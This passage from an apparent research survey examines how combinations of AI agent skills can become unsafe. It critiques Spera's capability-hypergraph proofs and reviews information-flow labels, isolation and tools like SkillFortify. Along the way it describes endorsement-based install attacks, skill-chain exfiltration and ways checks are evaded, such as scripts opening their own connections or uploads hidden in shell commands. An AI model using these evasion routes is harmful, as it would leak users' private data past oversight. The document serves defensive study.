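Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be hard. Suppose a harm needs 20 ingredients and two different skills can supply each one, for 40 skills in total. Every way of choosing one skill per ingredient gives a different minimal unsafe set, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. Spera suggests that preparing the list is manageable when each rule has few prerequisites, but here a chain of rules with two prerequisites each can collect the 20 ingredients and produce just as many sets.

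Finding the smallest unsafe set of skills is also hard. If a harm needs 100 ingredients and each skill supplies several of them, finding the fewest skills that supply all 100 is a set cover problem, and no known method solves every such problem quickly. Finding the smallest key of a database table, the fewest columns that determine all the others, is similarly hard. Removing skills one at a time quickly finds an unsafe set that would become safe if any one skill were removed, but there may be a smaller unsafe set with different members.

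Spera proposes preparing the full list in advance and then comparing it with the combined capabilities of any group of agents. But a simple safety check doesn't need the list. In the 40-skill example, computing one closure of all the installed skills takes about 120 steps, while the list has more than a million entries. The list is more useful for telling people which combinations to avoid.

### Errors about gains and next steps

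Spera claims that the amount a new capability adds to the closure never increases as the agent gains other capabilities, a property called submodularity. If this held, a greedy procedure that always adds the capability with the largest immediate gain would be guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

The three-capability proof contradicts this. Starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each add one capability to the closure on their own, but together they add three, so u₂ adds two after u₁. The interaction effect, calculated with these gains instead of success rates, is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, but under submodularity it can't be positive. Spera cites a theorem about rank functions and applies it to the size of a closure, which doesn't generally behave like a rank.

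The greedy guarantee can fail badly. Suppose u₁ and u₂ together unlock 100 other capabilities, two decoys each unlock one, and the agent can add only two capabilities directly. The greedy procedure chooses the decoys, because each immediately adds two capabilities (itself and the one it unlocks), while u₁ and u₂ each add only one. The agent ends up with four new capabilities instead of 102. Someone searching this way for dangerous combinations could miss pairs in which neither skill does anything notable alone.

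Spera's main practical proposal is an "audit surface", which he presents as a complete account of what an agent can safely acquire. It consists of the emergent capabilities the agent already reaches, a "near-miss frontier", and a ranking of the additions that would unlock the most. A capability is on the frontier if it is the only missing prerequisite of some rule and adding it would not make anything forbidden reachable. Spera claims that every safe way of gaining capabilities begins with one on the frontier.

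Suppose an agent has neither u₁ nor u₂, and the only rule is that together they give g, which is harmless. The agent lacks both of the rule's prerequisites, so the frontier is empty. Yet the agent can safely add u₁, then u₂, and reach g. Adding u₁ enlarges the closure without any rule applying, but Spera's proof assumes that the closure grows only when a rule applies.

A safety warning based on capabilities one step away would have the same blind spot. It wouldn't warn a user who has neither a file reader nor a network skill about combining them. Recalculating after the user installed one would identify the other, but that is too late if the user installs both as a bundle, so the check should cover the whole bundle at once.

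The ranking also has the fault of counting only the permitted capabilities that an addition would unlock, without excluding additions that also unlock something forbidden. An addition that unlocks ten useful capabilities and one forbidden one would score 11, because the addition itself is counted, and could come first in a list meant to show safe choices.

Spera also argues that a program can't divide the search for emergent capabilities into independent checks, because he claims the problem is P-complete, a class of problems that computer scientists doubt parallel processing can speed up much. But a program can divide the search if it only needs to learn whether any emergent capability exists. It first finds everything reachable through one-prerequisite rules, then checks each joint rule separately to see whether all its prerequisites are in that set and its result isn't. If no joint rule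 qualifies, nothing emergent can appear later. Deciding whether the agent can reach one particular capability is the problem that is hard to divide.

### The same rules in Datalog

Logicians have studied rules of this form for decades under the name Horn clauses. A Horn clause says that if several conditions all hold, then so does a conclusion. Datalog is a language for querying databases that uses such clauses as its rules. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, translates capability hypergraphs into Datalog and back. The ledger example becomes

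has(read files) and has(send messages) ⇒ has(leak the ledger)

has(leak the ledger) ⇒ forbidden

A set of capabilities is unsafe exactly when the program derives "forbidden". Translating the rules back gives the original hypergraph. The equivalence is correct but close to a change of notation, and Spera acknowledges that the resemblance between hyperedges and Horn clauses was already known. It is still useful because developers can run the check in existing database software. Some of that software also records which starting facts each conclusion depends on, so developers can see why a set of skills is unsafe.

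An appendix gives an example from a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities, numbered c1 to c12. Spera describes a billing set (c1 to c5) and a payment set (c1, c2 and c10) as individually safe but unsafe when combined, because c3 and c10 together lead to c12, which a payment-card security standard forbids. However, the same appendix has a rule by which c1 gives c3, so the payment set, which contains c1 and c10, reaches c12 without the billing set. Computing the closure of the payment set would have shown this.

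Datalog systems can also update their conclusions when a rule changes, without recalculating everything. Spera claims to prove that updating can be faster than recalculating by a factor that grows with the number of capabilities. His example for the largest gap doesn't work as written, because it relies on recalculating the gain from many candidate additions that are already in the closure, which the definition excludes. Adding capabilities that the agent can't yet reach would repair the example. The speedup matters little for an agent with a few dozen capabilities, because recalculating takes only a few thousand steps.

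The translation also shows that the rules can't express exceptions, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. For example, they can't represent an agent that can send a file unless the user has installed a skill that asks for confirmation, or one that can use two skills together unless ten others distract it. Spera says further work is needed on revocable capabilities, uncertain rules and capabilities whose meaning depends on context.

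### Joint prerequisites in 900 tool-use traces

Spera also measured how often tasks need several capabilities at once. He found at least one joint prerequisite in 42.6% of 900 traces in which a task uses several tools (95% interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% for traces from the benchmark ToolBench and 36.5% for those from TaskBench.

A program labelled the ToolBench traces. It marked a trace if some capability needed several others together and could not be reached through a chain of rules with one prerequisite each. Two people also labelled 50 of these traces by hand and agreed closely (kappa 0.81), but their agreement with each other doesn't show how often the program was right. Spera acknowledges that the program could systematically overcount or undercount. TaskBench's labels are more independent because it came with its own graphs of which tool calls depend on which.

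The paper is inconsistent about its data. One passage says that Spera validated his claims on four benchmarks, but the results table marks two of them, AgentBench and Gorilla, as pending, and another passage describes both as part of a planned follow-up. Spera's Datalog paper gives the same 42.6%, with the same interval, as the share of sessions in the 12-capability telecoms deployment. The figure can't describe both sets of data, so it is unclear what he measured.

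Even if the 42.6% figure is right, it doesn't show how often two harmless tools combine to cause harm. It suggests that ordinary arrows misrepresent many tasks that use several tools, but joint prerequisites are common in harmless work. For example, booking a flight may require both a price and a visa check. Spera says that his results don't record any actual safety incident.

He also counted how often different planners applied a joint rule before all its prerequisites were present. On traces with realistic delays between tool calls, a fixed workflow did this in 38.2% of the cases with joint prerequisites and an ordinary graph in 21.4%. The hypergraph never did, but its own rules define the mistake, and Spera presents the zero as a proven result, not an experimental finding. In these mistakes, the planner went ahead while a prerequisite was missing. That is nearly the opposite of two safe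 sets having an unsafe union, which is how the Datalog paper describes them.

### Rules that change with the model

A hypergraph can reveal a chain that nobody has noticed, but only if someone has written down every step. Before SCR-Bench tested endorsements, few people would have thought to write a rule that a reviewing skill and a marketplace together lead an agent to install something harmful. A closure computed without that rule would have marked the pair as safe.

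The rule would also have had to change for the next model, because Claude Opus 4.5 always accepted the endorsement but Opus 4.6 accepted it only about a quarter of the time.

Li and colleagues found similar variation in their chains of real skills. Attacks on the 612 chains succeeded 79.2% of the time on average across nine combinations of three models and three agent programs. But only about 46% of the chains that worked did so in all three agent programs, and a similar share worked with all three models. Rules written from tests on one model would therefore include many that fail on another, and would probably miss some that hold there. Xie and colleagues also give their graph a different set of edges for each task and session, so one fixed list of rules would be wrong for some requests.

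One response is to include every rule that might hold for any model. If the list is complete, a closure that contains nothing forbidden is good evidence of safety, because removing rules can only make the closure smaller. The drawback is false alarms, since the closure shows what is reachable, while the user may care more about what an agent is likely to do.

More detailed rules can remove some false alarms. A rule that only checks for reading files and sending messages would flag an agent that reads a public price list and emails it to a colleague. Li and colleagues track whether the data on a path is private or untrusted, and stop following the path if a step cleans the data or the user explicitly authorizes the action.

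Another response is to give each rule a probability, but rules that share a cause make the calculation harder. Suppose an agent opens a certain file in half of its runs, and opening it always yields both a password and an account name. A harm that needs both would occur in 50% of runs. Treating the two results as independent would give 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Spera first claimed that expected reachability could be calculated quickly, and later limited that claim to rules that are independent and share no earlier steps.

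A program could also learn the rules from records of what agents do. Spera at first gave a bound on how many records this would take, proportional to n²ᵏ/ε, where ε is the acceptable error, and later called the question open. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 415,000 records for 12 capabilities (n), rules with two prerequisites (k) and a 5% error. The records would also contain little information about combinations that nobody has used yet, which are the ones the model is supposed to help with.

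*Unsafe Only in Combination* (2026) instead estimates the strength of combinations from controlled tests. It turns existing security benchmarks into matched versions with different ingredients present, such as untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. It then gives each unsafe combination a weight. When an agent proposes an unsafe tool call, the method looks for the smallest change that makes the call safe. On three benchmarks, this cut the share of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%. These results cover known attacks and don't show that the weights would suit a different model.

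Testing for a three-way effect takes eight conditions. The interaction effect for three ingredients is

I = p(ABC) − p(AB) − p(AC) − p(BC) + p(A) + p(B) + p(C) − p(none)

If harm occurs in 80% of runs with all three ingredients and never with fewer, I is 0.80. If A and B alone cause harm in 80% of runs and adding C makes no difference, I is zero, and the correct rule has only A and B as prerequisites.

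Testing all pairs and triples of 12 capabilities requires 299 distinct conditions, including each capability alone and none at all. At fifty one-minute runs per condition, one machine would need about ten days to test one model on one request. Each three-way estimate could still be off by as much as 0.4, so the tests would find strong joint rules and miss many weak ones. A new model would require repeating all the tests.

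## When checks on single skills add up to a guarantee for the set

Nobody can test every combination of skills, and the tests go out of date whenever the model changes. Compositional reasoning avoids these tests by proving a property of each skill alone, then inferring a property of every set of those skills. The inference is valid for some properties but not others. If no skill can delete a file, and the agent can't do it unaided, then no set of skills can. But a set of skills might leak a secret even if no single skill can.

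### Assumptions and guarantees

Spera names two older methods as the closest relatives of his closure calculation: the assume-guarantee reasoning of Jones (1983) and the interface automata of de Alfaro and Henzinger (2001). In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that it keeps as long as the assumption holds. The simplest rule for two parts is:

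If A, assuming X, guarantees Y, and B, assuming Y, guarantees Z, then A and B together, assuming X, guarantee Z.

Suppose skill A turns an expense ledger into a report. Assuming the ledger keeps employees' names in one marked column (X), A guarantees that the files it puts in an outbox folder contain no names (Y). Skill B emails the files in the outbox. Assuming they contain no names, B guarantees that its emails contain none (Z). A reviewer can check A without knowing that B exists. If both skills pass their checks, the rule guarantees that the pair's emails contain no names as long as the ledger satisfies X.

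The conclusion fails if a third skill saves meeting notes in the same outbox. B's assumption is about the whole folder, so A can't guarantee it alone. The remedy is to check that each skill never puts a file containing a name in the outbox. The outbox starts empty, only skills change it, and each change keeps it free of names, so it never contains one. This argument works for any number of skills in any order, so 651 checks would cover every combination of the 651 skills that passed SkillReact's test.

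A shared rule can keep the same ingredient of a harm from every skill, whereas the two components in Spera's proof each kept one of the ingredients. But assume-guarantee reasoning, as Spera points out, proves only the property someone specified, while a closure lists everything the skills can reach.

Interface contracts apply the same idea to the point where two components meet. Henzinger, in *Interface-based Design 3*, gives the example of a division function that requires a nonzero divisor, which limits the data a client may supply. A file component instead limits the order of calls to open, then read, then close. A client that opens the file twice in a row is incompatible, and a program can detect this by comparing the two interfaces.

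With skills, the agent is the weak point. It can write to the outbox without using any skill, and nobody can prove that a language model will follow the shared rule, so something other than the model has to enforce it.

### Why "cannot leak" can fail for a connected pair

Non-interference makes "cannot leak" precise by requiring that private activity make no difference to what a public observer can see. For systems that may respond to the same input in several ways, as agents do, a common version requires that the same public outputs remain possible whatever happened in private.

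McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains that non-interference is a property of the whole set of possible runs. A tester can check a rule such as "no names in the outbox" one run at a time, because a single run can break it. But suppose any public output of a system can accompany any private input, so that watching the system reveals nothing. If someone removes every run except those in which the public output copies the previous private input, the system leaks everything, although each remaining run was also possible in the secure system.

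The general theories of composition cover two kinds of property of single runs. A safety property holds if nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually does. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, notes that information-flow properties are neither, so those theories don't apply to them.

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting systems can destroy non-interference. For example, two skills might handle private messages and each announce publicly, at the end of the day, whether the total number it sent and received was odd or even. Each also sends meaningless extra messages at random. Someone who watches only one of the skills learns nothing about the messages it received, because an extra message could have changed whether the total was odd or even.

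The two skills can be connected so that each sends its messages only to the other, while A also receives private messages from the user. Both count every message they exchange, including the extra ones. If they exchange 10 messages and the user sends A 3, A announces "odd" (13) and B announces "even" (10). Comparing the announcements shows that the user sent an odd number of messages, which neither announcement shows alone.

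The leak depends on feedback, meaning that each skill's output can reach the other. If B sent its messages somewhere else, its extra messages would again disguise its total. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives composition without feedback, and gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves it.

| Property of each part | Does it hold for the connected whole? |
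| - | - |
| A forbidden event never happens | Yes, if each part prevents it whatever the others do |
| Non-interference | Yes without feedback, not always with it |
| Separability (private and public activity don't affect each other in either direction) | Yes, even with feedback |

The favorable theorem doesn't apply to a shared session, because the agent can create feedback by passing any skill's output to any other skill and back again. Existing tools for checking ordinary programs don't provide a guarantee for the set either. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied the weaker condition that practical tools such as Jif and JSFlow enforce, and showed that two programs that each satisfy it can be insecure when they run side by side.

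### Labels that the runtime enforces

The runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, can provide a guarantee without anyone proving anything about the skills. It attaches a label to each piece of data and blocks any attempt to send the data to someone the label excludes. In *APPA* (2026), a label has two parts: R, the set of people who may read the data, and t, how far the system trusts its source. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

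(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

so only people allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as its less trusted source. Suppose Ana and Ben may read an expense ledger, but only Ana may read a salary file. A summary of both is for Ana alone. If the agent adds text from an unknown website, the summary also becomes untrusted.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the matching rule for outgoing data, that a tool call may send data only if every recipient may read it. The proof is that every value starts with the right set of readers, and combining values can only shrink that set. So only Ana may read anything derived from the salary file, no matter how many steps separate them, and the runtime blocks every other recipient.

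The proof doesn't depend on the skills or on whether the model is cautious, so it holds for any number of skills, including ones nobody has written yet. The outbox argument has the same form, but it relied on each skill to follow the rule, whereas this one relies on the runtime.

Li and colleagues repeated their phishing attack with the email-sending skill uninstalled, and it failed. Labels would stop that leak with both skills installed, because the attacker isn't among the people allowed to read the contract amounts. Labels would also block the odd-or-even announcements, since those derive from private messages. The trust part of the label could help against endorsements too. A reviewing skill that reads an untrusted package produces an untrusted verdict, so a rule requiring trusted approval for installations would block the package.

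The guarantee requires correct labels on all incoming data, labels that follow the data through every step, and a check at every point where data can leave. A skill's script that opens its own network connection would evade the check unless the operating system blocks it. Skills from a registry will often come without labels. *APPA* records such sources as unresolved and decides cautiously, so anything it allows would still be allowed after someone labelled the tool.

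*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) puts the check in code that the agent can't influence, so deceiving the agent doesn't disable the check. The code ensures that a separate language model compares the outgoing text with the private records, but the result is only as reliable as that model's judgment.

### What labels cost and what they miss

An agent's context mixes text from many sources, so the cautious assumption is that everything the model writes may derive from all of it. Under that assumption, once the agent has read Ana's salary file, it can write only to Ana for the rest of the session, even about a lunch menu. Researchers call this label creep, or label explosion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that labels no longer serve a purpose if every piece of data ends up with all of them.

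One response is the dual-LLM pattern, which CaMeL and FIDES use. A planning model has the tools but never sees untrusted data, and a second model without tools processes that data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the second model call tools as well, because labels limit what that model can do after it reads untrusted text.

Another response is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the other labels. *Sightline* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in data. With a small agent, Qwen3-8B, the method removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. It kept almost all the labels that mattered for attacks, and no attack call got past the trust rule. This is a good trade for many users, but it replaces a proof with a measured error rate, which could differ for another model or for an attacker who targets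 the estimator.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its own system, NeuroTaint, with FIDES on how well each tracks information through an agent. In 200 of the 400 test scenarios, information actually passed from a source to an outgoing action.

| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by FIDES | Flagged by NeuroTaint |
| - | - | - | - |
| All real flows | 200 | 108 | 187 |
| Overlapping wording | 30 | 29 | 30 |
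| Flow through several rewordings | 42 | 31 | 35 |
| Data affects only a decision | 40 | 17 | 37 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 5 | 28 |
| No flow (false alarms) | 200 | 106 | 16 |

FIDES flagged 54% of the real flows and 53% of the scenarios without one, so its warnings carried almost no information on this test. It did well when the output shared wording with the source and badly when information persisted into another session, as when a skill that writes to memory affects one the user installs later. NeuroTaint scored better, but its developers chose the scenarios, so the comparison probably favors it. It still missed 13 real flows and wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which unconnected texts covered similar topics.

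These misses are consistent with the proof about labels, because one of its conditions is that labels follow the data through every step. That condition is hard to meet when a model can reword a secret or let it affect a choice. The cautious assumption meets it within one context, but causes label creep.

### Keeping skills apart

If two groups of skills share no files, memory, context or accounts, a combination of skills from both can't do anything the groups couldn't do separately. Similarly, Mantel notes that a system whose private and public components have no connection satisfies most information-flow properties without further proof.

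Separating skills into isolated groups also leaves fewer combinations to test. With n skills in groups of g, the number of pairs falls from n(n − 1)/2 to n(g − 1)/2, which grows in proportion to n when g is fixed. Twelve skills in three groups of four have 18 pairs instead of 66, 12 triples instead of 220, and 45 non-empty subsets instead of 4,095. The 651 skills in groups of seven have 1,953 pairs instead of 211,575. At ten minutes per pair, one machine could test every pair in about two weeks instead of four years.

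The choice of groups can matter more than their size. Every pair that SkillReact flagged for data exfiltration combines a skill that reads files with one that sends data. Keeping the two kinds in separate sessions would remove all those pairs without testing, but the file-reading label is unreliable, so some skills would end up in the wrong group.

But people often install skills to connect them. A user who wants a summary of the ledger emailed to an accountant needs data to cross between the groups. An operator can allow a single one-way link, which avoids feedback, and inspect what passes through it. Claude Code's subagents aren't isolated in this sense because they edit the user's own files.

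*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the layout of a multi-agent system affects how much usefulness it loses to labels. Some layout features predicted this loss closely, with rank correlations of up to 0.96. Confining sensitive tool calls to particular agents reduced the loss but couldn't eliminate it. The paper concludes that systems also need declassification, the controlled removal of labels. Each removal needs its own justification, because the proof no longer covers data once its label is removed.

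### What Android apps could rely on

Phone apps pose a similar problem because they can pass data to one another and so combine their permissions. Wang and colleagues modeled SkillReact on two projects that studied this. COVERT introduced the analysis of permission leaks between apps, and MR-Droid later extended the analysis of risky communication to 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs. That is less than a fifth of the about 72 million possible pairs, perhaps because most apps have no way to contact each other.

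An Android app declares its communication points in a manifest, and the operating system controls which messages get through and behaves the same way each time, so analyzing manifests and code can predict a connection fairly well. With skills, a language model determines whether anything passes from one to another, and the result varies with the prompt and the model. Wang and colleagues treat this as the main difference from the Android work. The Android analyses are a good precedent for listing which connections between skills are possible, but not for predicting how often they occur.

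### What SkillFortify proves

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool that adds a proof to the usual scan of a single skill. It reads the skill's text and code and infers one of four access levels (none, read, write or admin) for each of eight resources, including files, the network and the shell. It then compares these levels with the ones the skill declares. If no inferred level is higher than the declared one, a theorem guarantees that no run of the skill will exceed the declaration. The theorem covers only the operations the tool extracts, so it excludes commands that a script assembles while running.

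Bhardwaj argues that this confinement carries over to pairs, so two skills that each stay within their declared levels will together stay within the higher of the two levels for each resource. That is correct, but the combined limit for a file reader and a network sender allows both reading files and sending data, which is all a leak requires. Bhardwaj leaves the analysis of such interactions to future work.

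SkillFortify's installer gives a stronger guarantee for sets of skills. It takes a list of permitted access and rejects any skill that needs more. If the list excludes the network, no collection of accepted skills can send data out, provided the skills' access levels are right and the agent has no network access of its own. But the installer would then reject at least 746 of SkillReact's 1,520 skills, which can send data out by SkillReact's labels.

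The names of the levels can also be misleading. SkillFortify counts an ordinary web request as reading from the network, but a request can send out stolen data in its URL. When a skill runs a command, SkillFortify assigns it shell access without working out what else the command reaches, so a skill that uploads code with "git push" might appear to need only the shell.

SkillFortify detected 250 of 270 malicious skills in Bhardwaj's benchmark and wrongly flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. A program generated all 540 skills, and the harmless ones were designed to contain nothing suspicious, so real skills would be a harder test. A rule meant to catch suspicious information flow fired 44 times but found no malicious skill that pattern matching had missed. Bhardwaj says the benchmark can't show whether the rule or the test cases caused this. Enforcement during a session has been designed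 but not built, so the current tool doesn't stop an installed skill from exceeding its declaration.

### Contracts for skills written in prose

A contract needs a fixed interface, but much of a skill is advice to a model. An instruction such as "send the summary to the relevant people" doesn't specify the recipients, so there is no promise about them to prove. Several projects try to add the missing structure. *SkillOps* (2026) represents each skill as a precondition, an operation, an output type, a check on that output and a list of known ways to fail. In *Skill-V* (2026), a skill written only in prose can guide the agent but can't be included in contract checks until someone adds an executable specification.

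Language models can write these specifications, as they do for SkillFuzz's search, but a model's reading of a skill doesn't prove what the skill does. *SkillSpec* (2026) derives what a skill should do and what it does, then compares the two. It found that reasoning about code was consistently reliable and that vague statements of intent were the main bottleneck.

According to *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), weak contract criteria provide little assurance, while rigid ones reject sensible behavior that the author didn't foresee. Someone also has to update the contracts and decide whether to trust them. For a guarantee about combinations, strictness matters most for what a skill writes to shared files and sends out, because other skills depend on those outputs.

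Even a precise contract isn't enforced if it is only more text in the context. *SkillGuard* (2026) points out that agent programs often have no dedicated loader to enforce any boundary, because the model itself decides what to load. *Harnessing Agent Skills* describes checks at the boundary, where a program tests the arguments and results of each call. Such a program can block an email to an unlisted address regardless of the skill's wording or how the model interprets it.
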